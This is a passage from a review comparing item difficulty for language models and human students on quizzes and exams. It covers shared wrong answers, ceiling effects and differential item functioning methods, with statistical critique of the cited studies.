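One way to avoid the ceiling effect is to handicap the model until it scores about as well as people. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) makes this possible, although the handicap had another purpose. The study collected 3,968 Japanese questions from a quiz app whose players press a buzzer and may answer before hearing the end of the question. The app records the share of players who get each question right, which averaged 41.6%.

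The researchers gave the full questions to GPT-4o and to two models trained heavily on Japanese text, Swallow 70B and Sarashina2 70B. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o answered 95.0% correctly, Sarashina2 91.8% and Swallow 87.0%. To imitate the buzzer, they also gave GPT-4o only the first three quarters, half or quarter of each question. With the first quarter, it scored 44.2%, close to the players' average.

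They then sorted the questions by type of answer. One split was whether the answer had its own article in the Japanese Wikipedia, appeared there only as a redirect, or did not appear at all. Another was the answer's script, which in Japanese often indicates a word's origin and also distinguishes numerical answers.

| Type of answer | Questions | GPT-4o, full question | GPT-4o, first quarter | Players |
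|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own Wikipedia article | 3,042 | 96.6% | 47.0% | 41.9% |
| Redirect only | 486 | 92.2% | 42.6% | 41.1% |
| No Wikipedia entry | 440 | 87.3% | 26.3% | 40.5% |
| Numerical | 141 | 92.2% | 18.4% | 39.7% |
| All questions | 3,968 | 95.0% | 44.2% | 41.6% |

Whether the answer was in Wikipedia made almost no difference to the players. GPT-4o's error rate on full questions rose from 3.4% when the answer had its own article to 12.7% when it had no entry. The gap persisted when GPT-4o saw only the first quarter of each question and scored about as well as the players overall. It then answered 47.0% of questions correctly when the answer had its own article and 26.3% when it had no entry. A ceiling effect cannot explain that difference, so here the models and people do find different questions hard.

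The cause is less certain. Models learn a lot from Wikipedia, but words with their own article there are also more common elsewhere on the web. Part of the difference might come from marking, because answers without an article have less standard spellings. The researchers used GPT-4o itself to accept spelling variants, and its judgments matched a person's in 493 of 500 test cases, so this problem is probably minor.

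The first-quarter comparison is weaker evidence on numerical answers, because the beginning of a question may not show the model what to count, while players decide for themselves when to press the buzzer. With the full question, all three models still did worse on numerical answers than on their own average, and the players' share fell only from 41.6% to 39.7%. The researchers suggest that such questions require the model to combine many facts. For example, to answer how many of the 50 US states have a coastline, it must combine facts about whether each state has a coast.

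Model errors rose with human errors overall. In half of the settings, though, the models made the most errors on questions that only 20% to 40% of the players missed, not on the hardest ones. One such question asks for a portable light used in camping whose name comes from the Ancient Greek for "torch". 67% of the players correctly answered "lantern", while GPT-4o often answered "torch".

The skill of the app's players is unknown, and quiz questions test recall of facts more than understanding. GPT-4o is also an old model. The result shows that a gap can exist at equal overall scores, but not how large it is for current models.

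### Whole exams and newer models

Early comparisons on full exams found that models trailed students. *TMMLU+* (Tam, Pai and colleagues, 2024) collected Taiwanese exam questions and had human results for 44 of its subjects. In these now outdated results, people averaged 68.2%, compared with 62.1% for Qwen-72B and 58.4% for GPT-4. Qwen-72B did better than people on the hard questions but worse overall, because most of the questions were easy.

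This result follows from the definition of "hard". Tam and colleagues called a question hard if at most 25% of people answered it correctly. Each question had four options, so a program guessing blindly would also get about 25%. People score below that level when a wrong option tempts them, and any respondent who isn't tempted by it will beat them. A model would have to beat both the people and the guesser by a clear margin to show that it is strong where people are weak.

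In a 2026 study in the *Journal of Science Education and Technology*, Yacobson, Schleifer and Bar-Dov compared ChatGPT 4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro with more than 139,000 high-school students on 120 Hebrew multiple-choice items from the national chemistry matriculation exam. All three models scored significantly below the students. Pictures and multi-step reasoning made items harder for the models.

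All three models were from 2024, so the ranking may not hold for the models students can use now. ChatGPT 5.2 scored 97% on Japan's unified entrance exam in January 2026, which suggests that newer models are much better. Some pictures still cause difficulty, as GPT-5.2's failure on the Trento drone item shows.

South Korea's college entrance exam offers a better test of recent models, because human error rates exist for individual items. In *KCSAT-ML*, Park, Kim and Kim (2026) compiled ten years of the exam's maths papers and found these rates for 339 items. The rates come from the education platform of the public broadcaster EBS, which collects answers right after each exam from a large share of the candidates, typically hundreds of thousands. The researchers showed the models each item as an image of the printed page and asked for a short answer, so that the models couldn't guess from a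 list of options. Because the students answered the items in their original format, their error rates are an approximate guide to the difficulty of the altered items.

With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 scored 8.8% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 13.3%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.4% with reasoning set to low. At higher reasoning settings, GPT-5.1 scored 93.2%, Claude Opus 4.5 87.6% and Gemini 3 Pro 99.4%. Gemini 3 Pro therefore missed about two of the 339 items, too few to show whether its mistakes follow the students' pattern. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 got all 46 of its Korean maths items right in the November 2026 test described earlier.

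The share of students who missed an item explained 27% of the variation in average model accuracy when the models used little or no reasoning, and 18% when they used more. These figures correspond to correlations of about 0.52 and 0.42 in magnitude, which are higher than most of those on the American school tests, partly because an average over many models is less noisy than a single model's result. The number of marks examiners assigned to an item explained only 15% and 5%, so the students' results predicted what the models would find hard much better than the examiners' judgement did.

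Park and colleagues also fitted a line for each model, relating its error rate on an item to the students' error rate. A slope of 1 means the model's error rate rises as much as the students', and a slope of 0 means the items students find hard are no harder for the model. Reasoning raised the slope from 0.44 to 0.88 for the small Qwen3-VL-2B, but lowered it for the strongest commercial models, leaving their slopes below 0.4.

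Much of this follows from arithmetic, because the slope is zero for a model that fails every item or none, and can be steep only in between. Agreement by this measure will therefore rise and then fall as models improve, even if the order of items from easiest to hardest for them never changes. The best models still had slopes above zero, so their few mistakes were more common on the items that students tended to miss.

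Models sometimes solved questions that most students missed and failed easier ones. On the 23 items that at least 93% of students missed, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL with reasoning solved nine and the 32-billion version solved six, including four that both solved. On 204 easier items, which fewer than 60% of students missed, switching on reasoning made the 32-billion version fail 11 that it had solved without it. The larger open model GPT-OSS-120B failed four in the same way. These are small shares, but the researchers saw the same effect in three model families, and students who work longer on an easy question don't usually change a right answer to a wrong one.

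Using their own score, the difficulty-aligned reasoning gain, they draw the stronger conclusion that two models with nearly equal marks can fail on nearly opposite kinds of items. They take the share of items on which the model's error rate exceeds the students' and measure how far it drops when reasoning is switched on. The score is the drop among hard items (missed by at least 76% of students) minus the drop among easy ones (missed by at most half). Claude Sonnet 4 scored −4.0 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored +24.3.

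The score depends on a model's error rates without reasoning as well as with it. Suppose that with reasoning two models both miss 10% of the easy items and 10% of the hard ones, and that each gives the same answer every time. Without reasoning, one of them misses every item, so its error rate drops by 90 points in both groups and its score is 0. The other already solves a quarter of the easy items without reasoning, so its drops are 90 points on hard items and 65 on easy ones, and its score is +25. The two models have the same error rates with reasoning, yet their scores differ by almost as much as those of the two Claude models. A gap of that size therefore does not establish that two models fail on different questions when both are reasoning. Establishing that would require comparing their error rates with reasoning on the easy and the hard items.

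Models make more mistakes on harder exams, though fewer than one might expect. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) used questions in electrical and computer engineering, testing each of four models, including Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in two languages. The models answered 48.3% of the questions correctly in all eight runs and 6.5% in none. The four models also tended to miss the same questions, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.47, much as the open models resembled one another on the American and Cambridge tests. The study has no results from the doctoral applicants, so it does not show whether they missed the same questions as the models.

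## Whether models choose the same wrong answers as students

A model and a student can both miss a question but choose different wrong answers. A 2025 study of publicly downloadable models found that they picked students' most common wrong option more often than they would have by guessing. But models also pick the same wrong options as each other, so their overlap with students is weak evidence that they share students' misconceptions. On a newer physics test with many drawings, the mistakes models repeated most often were never the students' most common ones.

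### Overlap on 3,202 items

Most of the evidence for overlap comes from Liu and colleagues, who introduced the alignment score. They tested Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on 3,202 four-option items for which they had the share of students who chose each option. These models are now well behind current ones.

They first tested whether a model gives higher probability to the wrong answers that more students choose. When they used the probability of each option's letter, the correlation with students' choices was between 0.28 and 0.37, depending on the model. When they used the probability of the option's text, it was 0.13 to 0.18. The models' preferences therefore account for 8% to 14% of the variation in students' choices when measured by letter, and 2% to 3% when measured by text. The text correlation may be lower partly because a long or oddly worded option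 gets a low probability however tempting it is.

The letter measure has a different weakness because some models favour certain letters whatever the options are. Ali (2026) compared 24 models in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* and found that, apart from overall skill, the largest pattern across questions was a preference for certain letters. The preference stayed with the letter when the options were reordered. This pattern depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which Liu and colleagues also tested. A letter preference creates matches with students only if the students' favourite distractors tend to have the same letters, so it probably weakens the correlations more than it inflates them.

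Liu and colleagues found that when a model got a question wrong, it chose the students' most common wrong answer roughly 49% to 59% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

Chance is a low bar, because students' wrong answers cluster, and so a single student would beat it too. Liu and colleagues do not report how often a student would match, but their own figures allow a rough estimate. The alignment score gives a model full marks for choosing the students' favourite distractor and partial marks for a less popular one, so its average is

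alignment = m + (1 − m) × q

where m is the match rate and q is the popularity of the other distractors the model chose, relative to the favourite. The reported alignment scores lie near 0.75. With a match rate of 54%, the middle of the range, q comes to about 0.46.

If the two less popular distractors on a typical item each draw 46% as many students as the favourite, a random pick would score 0.64 on alignment. A randomly chosen student who missed the item would have a 52% chance of having picked the favourite and would score 0.74 on average, almost exactly the models' score. This calculation treats all items as alike and assumes that the models have no preference between the two less popular distractors, so it could easily be off by several points. It suggests that a model's wrong answer was about as typical of the class as one student's wrong answer.

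Matching one student is weak evidence that a model has the same preferences among wrong answers as students do. A model that had the same preferences as a whole class and always gave its most probable answer would choose the class's most popular distractor nearly every time it went wrong, far more often than 54% of the time.

### Thin data behind some of the matches

Liu and colleagues kept an item if at least 50 students had answered it and more than 5% had got it wrong. An item that barely qualified could have only three students who got it wrong, so two of them choosing the same distractor would be enough to make it the "most common" mistake. Suppose the distractors would draw 30%, 20% and 15% of a large group. In a sample of three wrong answers, the 30% distractor would rank first only 51% of the time, with ties broken at random.

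This problem makes overlap harder to detect. A model that always chose the true favourite would appear to match on only about half of such items, so the real match rate could be higher than the reported one, by an amount that depends on how many items are near the limit.

The match rates are also hard to compare between models, because each covers a different set of items. The margin of error is about 2 percentage points for the smallest model and 5 for the largest. Much of the spread from 49% to 59% could come from noise or from differences in the items. Comparing the models only on items they all missed would remove those differences, but would leave at most 435 items, the number the largest model missed.

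### The Trento inventory

The relativity inventory from Trento allows a more recent comparison, with stronger models. For each item, Tufino and colleagues list the most common wrong option for each model and for the 267 students. A model got an item wrong at least once in 20 cases, and in seven of these its most common wrong option was also the students'. Since each item has three or four wrong options, random picks would produce five to seven matches.

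The table shows eight of the 21 items, including every item on which a model chose the same wrong option in more than a quarter of its 30 runs. The percentages are shares of all answers, right and wrong.

| Item | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2, reasoning off | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (drone crossing a river) | C, 7% | C, 40% | C, 100% | B, 9% |
| 6 | no errors | no errors | B, 13% | B, 43% |
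| 10 | A, 7% | A, 23% | A, 17% | A, 12% |
| 15 (fluid on a frictionless slope) | no errors | no errors | E, 93% | A, 30% |
| 16 (fluid on a rough slope) | D, 27% | D, 43% | A, 70% | C, 24% |
| 17 (pendulum in free fall) | no errors | no errors | B, 40% | A, 27% |
| 20 | B, 3% | B, 87% | B, 47% | A, 42% |
| 21 (orbital motion) | no errors | no errors | D, 57% | A, 10% |

In all seven matches, the model chose the wrong option in at most 23% of its runs. In the ten cases where a model chose one wrong option in more than a quarter of its runs, the students' most common wrong answer was always a different one.

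The models also mostly avoided the distractors that misled students most. On six items, at least 30% of the students chose the same distractor. All three models answered three of those items correctly in every run, including item 11, which only 30% of the students got right. On the other three items, a model's most common mistake matched the students' only for GPT-5.2 on item 6, and it made that mistake in four of 30 runs.

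Tufino and colleagues read the written explanations and traced most of the models' errors to misread drawings. On item 4, Gemini 3 Pro misread the picture in the same way as GPT-5.2. In two thirds of the runs when it chose option D, it also added the assumption that boats are generally slower than drones. A student who misunderstands relative motion wouldn't usually make that mistake.

These errors may not last. Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro in March 2026, less than four months after releasing it, so Tufino and colleagues checked its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at a higher temperature. The score on item 20 rose from 13% to 100%, while the score on item 4 fell from 40% to 17%. GPT-5.2 also did much better on some items with its reasoning mode on, going from 7% to 90% on item 15.

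### An error caused by one translated word

One of the largest gaps between GPT-5.2 and the students came from a translation. The English version of item 1 used "comoving" for the Italian *solidale al corpo*, which means roughly "fixed to the body". With that wording, GPT-5.2 was wrong in 97% of its runs, while 87% of the students answered correctly. "Comoving" has a specialised sense in some treatments of relativity that the Italian phrase lacks, and GPT-5.2 answered as if the question used that sense.

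When the researchers replaced "comoving" with "attached", GPT-5.2 got the item right in 80% of its runs, and in 97% with medium reasoning. The published averages use the reworded item. Both Gemini models scored 100% with either wording, so the original word caused problems only for GPT-5.2. If the researchers had not looked into the cause, item 1 would have seemed like strong evidence that a model fails where students succeed.

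### How often a model repeats one wrong answer

Tufino and colleagues also conclude that models' wrong answers are more concentrated than students'. They measured how spread out the answers to each item were, and all three models' answers were significantly less spread out than the class's. But this comparison covers every item, including the many that the models always got right, so it partly reflects their higher scores. They also compared repeated answers from one model with a single answer from each student, and a student with a misconception might well give the same wrong answer 30 times too.

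A much larger study shows how often one model repeats its mistakes. In *Multilingual Performance of a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence System*, Kortemeyer, Babayeva and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, now an old model, 54 physics concept inventories in up to 35 languages. They showed it a screenshot of each of the 4,674 items three times. GPT-4o got 1,163 items wrong all three times, and on 53% of these it chose the same wrong option each time. Picking at random among four distractors would have produced the same option all three times on 6.25% of them. On the items it missed exactly twice, the two wrong answers matched 66% of the time, against 25% by chance.

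Consistency of this kind shows that the model has a stable reason for its answer, but not that students share that reason. The study has no data on which options students chose. For comparison, if three students are drawn at random from those who missed the ball item in the first section, there is a 43% chance that all three chose the same distractor. Such agreement among students reflects a common misconception, but agreement among three runs of one model could equally come from a misread graph. GPT-4o was right on 49% of the items that required reading an image, compared with 81% of text-only items.

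When GPT-4o missed an item all three times in English, it got only 18% of its answers right on the versions in other languages, compared with 82% for items it had always answered correctly in English. For missed items without images, the figure was 16%, so misread pictures cannot explain the whole pattern. Clumsy wording in one language cannot explain it either, unless the translators carried it over from the original.

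### Python questions that no student answered

Programming courses have long catalogued beginners' misconceptions, so they are a good place to look for mistakes that models and students share. *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?* (Yeltekin, 2026) starts from a catalogue of 30 misconceptions about Python. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 wrote two questions for each, one with four options and one true-or-false, and a manual check led to changes in four of the 60. Each question has a wrong answer that a person with the misconception should give.

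In one of them, a program checks whether a list contains anything and whether its first element is 1. The list is empty, so the first condition fails, Python skips the second, and the program prints "safe". Someone who thinks that Python always evaluates both conditions would expect an error, because an empty list has no first element, and one of the distractors describes that error.

Yeltekin gave the questions to 13 models. The six from Anthropic and OpenAI, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, answered all 60 correctly, as did Qwen3 30B. The other six models made 30 mistakes in total, 20 of them by two Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters. For this test, Yeltekin reports only how many questions each model got right, not which wrong options it chose.

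No students answered the questions either. The catalogue describes real misconceptions, but how many students would choose each matching option is unknown, and so is whether some other distractor would tempt them more. The true-or-false half could not separate the causes of a mistake even with student data, because there is only one wrong answer to give. The study shows that strong models avoid these well-known traps. It cannot show whether weaker models fall into the same ones as students. (A separate part of it told models to answer as if they held the misconception, which tests imitation.)

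### Why a model and a student might share a wrong answer

When a model chooses the same wrong option as most of the students who missed a question, it may have learned the students' mistaken idea from text written by people. The option could also look right to anyone who doesn't know the answer, or the question could be ambiguous, so that the "wrong" option is a sensible answer to another reading of it.

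The best evidence for learned misconceptions dates from 2023, when *Could an Artificial-Intelligence agent pass an introductory physics course?* tested an early ChatGPT on the Force Concept Inventory. ChatGPT scored 18 out of 30. On two separate items, it chose the option that fits a common belief among beginners, that an object acting on another exerts the greater force. Making the same conceptual mistake on different items looks more like a misconception than a single match does. But a model may also pick up the inventory's items, or discussions of students' answers to them, from its training text.

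Newer models have a lot of information about student misconceptions and can use it without making the mistakes themselves. Zengaffinen, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Model Incorrect Student Reasoning?*, asked DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 to write three distractors for each of 429 school maths problems. The models usually solved the problem correctly first, then worked through likely errors and chose among the resulting wrong answers. With reasoning, the models' sets included 52% of the distractors written by human experts. Most failures came from solving the problem incorrectly or choosing badly among the possible distractors, and supplying the correct answer raised the match with the experts' distractors by 8%.

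Predicting which distractor students will choose is harder. In *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), a model with 80 billion parameters predicted the students' most common wrong answer about half the time, compared with roughly a third by chance. Liu and colleagues found a similar match rate for models' own mistakes, though on different items. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) reports that even models acting as students seldom favour the same distractor as real students.

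If some wrong options are plausible to anyone, that would explain why models agree with one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. In a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

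On Kim's four-option questions, models agreed with one another at least as often as Liu's models agreed with students. Attractive distractors could produce both results without any shared misconception. But Kim and colleagues also found more agreement between models from the same company or with the same architecture, so some of that agreement comes from how the models were built. Agreement among models alone is therefore not enough to conclude that a distractor would attract everyone.

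There is more direct evidence that a well-written wrong option can mislead a model. *From Test-taking to Cognitive Scaffolding* (2025) gave models distractors from English exams, each with a rationale, and asked whether to accept or reject them. GPT-5 and Claude did much worse at this than at finding the right answer, particularly when the distractor was partly true. An argument for a partly true option can mislead someone with no prior misconception, so students and models could both fall for it.

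Students' own answers help to narrow down the causes. Diener, Frick and Kriek (2026), in *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors*, measure how scattered a class's wrong answers are by their entropy:

entropy = −Σ p × log₂(p)

where p is the share of the class that chose a given distractor and the sum runs over the distractors. They compare it with the value for a class whose wrong answers are spread evenly. For the ball item, with shares of 45%, 9% and 6%, the entropy is 1.07 bits, against 1.39 if the same 60 students had spread out evenly. For an item with shares of 30%, 20% and 15%, it is 1.40 against 1.43, which is nearly random.

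Diener and colleagues checked the method on a standard mechanics inventory covering misconceptions that researchers had already documented through interviews. On the items with the most concentrated wrong answers, most students who were wrong had chosen the option written for the known misconception. A match between a model and students on these items is therefore better evidence of a shared misconception than a match on items where wrong answers scatter. Liu's average includes both kinds of items. Even on concentrated items, a match could come from wording that misleads both students and models.

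Faulty items become a bigger problem as models improve. Suppose that the answer key was wrong for 2% of Liu's items, or 64, and that both the models and the best-informed students chose the correct option on them. If that option was also the students' most common choice among those marked wrong, all 64 items would count as matches. They would make up 4% of the smallest model's misses but 15% of the largest's. If both models matched the students on half of their other misses, their match rates would be 52% and 57%. The larger model would seem to err more like a student because a larger share of its answers marked wrong were correct.

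The same effect could partly explain another of Kim's findings, that more accurate models agree more on their wrong answers, even when the models come from different companies. As real mistakes become rarer, the answer keys that most need checking are those for questions where strong models all give the same "wrong" answer.

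## Which kinds of question favour students or models of equal overall score

GPT-5.2 outscored the Trento students overall but failed the drone item every time. To judge whether an item is unusually hard for a model, we therefore have to account for how well the model does on the rest of the test. Test designers have methods for this, developed to look for bias between groups of people. An item shows differential item functioning, or DIF, if equally able respondents from two groups have different chances of answering it correctly. For example, a maths item in difficult language may be harder for pupils still learning the language than for native speakers who are equally good at maths.

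Allowing for ability can greatly change how many questions appear to favour one group. *Gender Fairness within the Force Concept Inventory* (2017) compared men and women on the best-known physics inventory. It found significant differences in difficulty on many items when it assumed the two groups were equally able. When it instead matched men and women by total score, only one item on the pre-course test showed large differential item functioning (DIF), and four showed small or moderate DIF.

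### Matching respondents before comparing them

For each item, the researcher counts each respondent's correct answers on all the other items. This count, called the rest score, serves as a proxy for ability. It excludes the item being studied so that a respondent's result on that item doesn't affect the matching. The researcher then compares students and model runs with similar rest scores. If the runs do clearly better or worse than the students on the item, it has differential item functioning (DIF).

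In an invented example, 200 students and 100 model runs take a 21-item test, and on one item both groups are right 70% of the time.

| Correct answers on the other 20 items | Students right | Model runs right |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 14 | 50 of 100 | 6 of 20 |
| 15 to 20 | 90 of 100 | 64 of 80 |
| Everyone | 140 of 200 | 70 of 100 |

Within each band, the model does worse than the students. It looks as good as they do overall only because most of its runs are in the stronger band.

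The Mantel-Haenszel method reduces such a table to a single number, the common odds ratio. Suppose that a band has N respondents, of whom A students are right and B wrong, while C model runs are right and D wrong. Then

odds ratio = Σ(A × D / N) / Σ(B × C / N)

with the sums running over the bands. Here it is 13.8 / 6.1, or about 2.3, so at equal ability the students' odds of success are 2.3 times the model's. A ratio of 1 means no DIF. Under guidelines from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation behind the TOEFL and GRE exams, a ratio below 1.5 is negligible and one of 2 or more is large. For ratios below 1, the same limits apply to the inverse.

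Logistic regression does the same job without cutting the respondents into bands:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃(R × G)

P is the chance of a correct answer, R is the rest score, and G is 0 for a student and 1 for a model. If β₂ is −0.8 and β₃ is 0, the model's odds of answering correctly are 0.45 times those of a student with the same rest score. If that student has a 75% chance, the model has a 57% chance.

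The last term lets the gap change with ability. With β₂ = −2.8 and β₃ = 0.2, the gap disappears at a rest score of 14. Below that, models do worse than students with the same score, and above it they do better. Mantel-Haenszel can miss an item like this because it averages the two opposite gaps. To decide whether an item has DIF, the researcher fits the formula with and without the group terms and checks how much those terms improve the fit.

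### Six chatbots on a chemistry test and an entrance exam

*Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026) uses these methods to compare chatbots with students, which the researchers believe had not been done before. They used a 22-item chemistry test that 931 high-school students had taken to prepare for their matriculation exam, and the 40-item quantitative section of a university entrance exam, taken by more than 4,800 candidates. Both included figures and formulas.

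The researchers tested an older and a newer chatbot from each of three companies: GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5. They uploaded each test as a PDF, asked only for a list of final answers, and repeated this 20 times per chatbot. They then treated the 120 runs as one group of respondents, although 20 runs of one model are much more alike than 20 students are.

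On the chemistry test, the published results average 71% for the students and 76% for the chatbots. These averages are close, but the two groups' results on individual questions differ greatly. Across the 22 questions, the correlation between the students' and the chatbots' shares of correct answers is −0.07. With so few questions, the true value could be anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.4, but there is no evidence that the two groups found the same questions hard.

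Logistic regression flagged ten of the chemistry items:

| Item | Students correct | Chatbot runs correct | Favoured at equal ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 56.3% | 86.5% | Chatbots |
| 16 | 42.9% | 91.7% | Chatbots |
| 17 | 48.4% | 97.9% | Chatbots |
| 19 | 37.4% | 80.2% | Chatbots |
| 5 | 92.1% | 80.2% | Students |
| 6 | 91.8% | 47.9% | Students |
| 7 | 96.8% | 66.7% | Students |
| 14 | 82.7% | 45.8% | Students |
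| 15 | 78.3% | 36.5% | Students |
| 22 | 65.8% | 24.0% | Students |

It also flagged ten of the 40 entrance-exam items, six favouring the chatbots and four the students. Mantel-Haenszel flagged many more, 17 in chemistry and 29 in the entrance exam. Neither method flagged chemistry item 20, which every chatbot run but only 55% of the students answered correctly. This may be because an odds ratio has no finite value when one group makes no mistakes.

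Zeinfeld's team ran a placebo test to see how often the methods raise false alarms. They replaced the chatbots with 60 randomly chosen students, so any flagged item was a false alarm, and repeated this 50 times for each test. Logistic regression flagged nothing on the entrance exam. In chemistry, it flagged items 5, 9 and 10 in 8 to 11 of the 50 repetitions. Success on these three items barely correlated with success on the rest of the test (0.04 to 0.11). The researchers therefore recommend using logistic regression and dropping items with a correlation below 0.20, the usual minimum for acceptable discrimination. This rule removes item 5 from the table above.

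They also conclude that Mantel-Haenszel is too noisy to rely on alone, but their counts only weakly support this. It flagged most of the entrance-exam items at least once, but this came to 67 false alarms in 2,000 checks, or 3.4%. In chemistry it raised 28 false alarms in 1,100 checks, while logistic regression raised between 31 and 40. A false-alarm rate of about 3% cannot explain why Mantel-Haenszel flagged 17 of 22 items in the comparison with real chatbots.

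Neither figure accounts for the similarity between runs of the same model. The placebo groups had 60 different people, whereas a single chatbot that misreads one drawing the same way each time can add 20 identical mistakes to the chatbots' results.

### Two methods that point in opposite directions

Zeinfeld and colleagues also distrusted Mantel-Haenszel because it often disagreed with logistic regression about which group an item favoured. Both methods flagged the same ten chemistry items and the same ten entrance-exam items, and in fact they disagreed about the direction on all 20. Two noisy methods would agree on some items, so complete opposition suggests that the labels for one method are reversed, perhaps because the software treated the students as the group under study and the chatbots as the baseline.

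The chemistry results indicate that the Mantel-Haenszel labels are the ones that are reversed. The chatbots scored lower than the students on all eight items that this method marks as favouring chatbots, and higher on all nine that it marks as favouring students. Matching students and chatbots by score can reverse a raw gap, but is unlikely to reverse one as large as the gap on item 6. That item could favour chatbots only if students with similar scores on the other items did worse than the chatbots' 48%, yet 92% of all students answered it correctly and the chatbots were slightly stronger overall.

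The possible reversal of the labels is inferred from the published tables, and the researchers treat the disagreement between the two methods as real. They present items 6 and 7 as cases where the chatbots have an advantage that a comparison of averages would miss. If the labels are reversed, these items no longer show that advantage, and the two methods agree on the direction of every item that both flagged. This agreement would make the logistic regression results more credible.

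### What the chemistry experts saw in the flagged items

Two chemistry experts, one of whom leads the national team that analyses the matriculation exams each year, examined the items that logistic regression had flagged and concluded that the chatbots did well where a firm rule gives the answer but a common misconception suggests a wrong one. Item 12 can mislead students who think that table salt consists of atoms rather than ions. Item 17 concerns the conservation of matter, and a student can get it wrong by considering only the original piece of metal instead of everything in the experiment. The chatbots answered item 17 correctly in 98% of their runs, compared with 48% of the students.

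They did relatively badly on items 6 and 7, which rely on drawings of particles in solution. One drawing leaves out the water molecules, a convention that chemistry students learn to expect. Items 14 and 15 depend on implied meaning. Item 14 gives the volume of one mole of gas, and the respondent has to realise that this applies only to the gases in the reaction. It also requires a multi-step calculation, and the experts thought that mistakes there could carry over into item 15. Item 15 mentions that the volumes "were measured under the same conditions", a hint that equal volumes of gas contain equal numbers of molecules.

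The finding about drawings has the most support from other studies. GPT-4o also did much worse on physics items with images than on text items. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions* (García-Hidalgo, 2026) found the same with GPT-5.2 and three Claude 4.5 models on Spain's January 2026 entrance exams for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. The models' odds of answering correctly were about a third as high on items with images as on other items, and about a ninth as high when the models were not shown the images.

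The finding about long calculations is less secure. Item 16 also takes several steps, because the respondent has to track a solution's volume and concentration as an experimenter changes it, but the chatbots beat the students on it by 49 points. So the number of steps alone cannot be the problem. Implied wording, the mixture of gases and liquids, or the instruction to return only final answers could have made item 14 hard, and that instruction would probably have hurt the older models most.

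The experts knew which group each item favoured before they looked for a reason, and they did not examine items without DIF. Many chemistry items probably have an implied condition or a tempting misconception, so the experts would have had to compare flagged with unflagged items to learn whether these features are more common in the flagged ones. They also had no written reasoning to examine, since the chatbots returned only letters or numbers. Tufino's team, by contrast, could read the models' explanations and see which part of a drawing the models had misread.

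The chatbots' success on misconception items is compatible with the overlap that Liu and colleagues found between models' and students' wrong answers, though Zeinfeld and colleagues consider the two results to be at odds. DIF concerns how often a model is right, while Liu's match rate concerns only the items that it gets wrong. A model could answer nine misconception items in ten correctly and still choose the students' most common wrong answer on the tenth.

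### Why an advantage on one item implies a disadvantage elsewhere

DIF shows only relative strengths, because the score used for matching comes from the same test. A respondent who is unusually weak on some items has to be unusually strong on others to reach the same total. Suppose that 5 of 20 items need a diagram, and that a model misses all 5 but gets 12 of the 15 text items (80%) right. Students with the same total who find diagrams no harder than text get about 9 of the 15 text items (60%) right. Compared with these students, the model seems especially good at text items, but it has no advantage over students who get 80% of them right.

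Some of the chatbots' advantage on the misconception items could therefore arise because they do worse on drawings but are matched with students on total score. This probably doesn't explain the whole advantage, since the gap on item 17 is so wide. Test designers often reduce the problem by removing the flagged items from the matching score and repeating the analysis, but the procedure that Zeinfeld and colleagues describe doesn't include this step.

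The method also cannot detect an advantage spread evenly over the whole test. The textbook chapter *Differential Item Functioning* points out that if every item is biased against one group, no score from the test itself can separate the bias from a real difference in ability. A model that had seen all the questions during training would do better on all of them, and the analysis would treat it as more able. If it had seen only some of the questions, those would appear to favour models. Zeinfeld and colleagues acknowledge that earlier exposure may explain some of the newer chatbots' high scores.

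Those high scores cause another difficulty, because students and models can be matched only where their scores overlap. The team removed students whose rest scores were outside the chatbots' range. The chatbots' scores formed two clusters, with older models lower and newer ones higher, so an item's result combines a comparison of older models with middling students and a comparison of newer models with the best students.

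### Whether one ability scale fits both people and models

Matching students and models by score makes sense only if the score measures the same ability in both. Sühr and colleagues warn against giving AI systems tests calibrated on people, and add that the concept of the ability itself may not apply to AI. Psychologists define abilities by studying people, who have bodies and social lives, and the patterns in a model's behaviour may need different categories.

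ETS's *how do we evaluate large language models* gives an example of a hidden assumption. The designer of a critical-thinking test allows for differences in how well people read but assumes they can all count and know the points of the compass. A language model reads extremely well but may lack one of those basic skills. If it fails an item that involves walking north and then east, the failure may have nothing to do with critical thinking.

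Researchers can test the assumption of a single scale by looking at which items respondents tend to get right together. Factor analysis explains these patterns by a small number of underlying abilities, called factors. An item's loading on a factor is how strongly success on the item depends on that factor. If all the items load on one factor for students, their total score is a fair summary. If models' results need two factors, such as chemistry knowledge and reading drawings, a student and a model with the same total can have quite different abilities.

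García-Hidalgo used the Spanish exams to test directly whether models behave like stronger students on the same scale. He ran the four models in 12 configurations, which differed in prompt and reasoning effort, and compared their results with the candidates' on 828 items. The correlation between human and model facility was 0.40. He then simulated people and models sharing one scale, with the models having the same advantage on every item, and the correlation was 0.63 (range 0.59 to 0.66).

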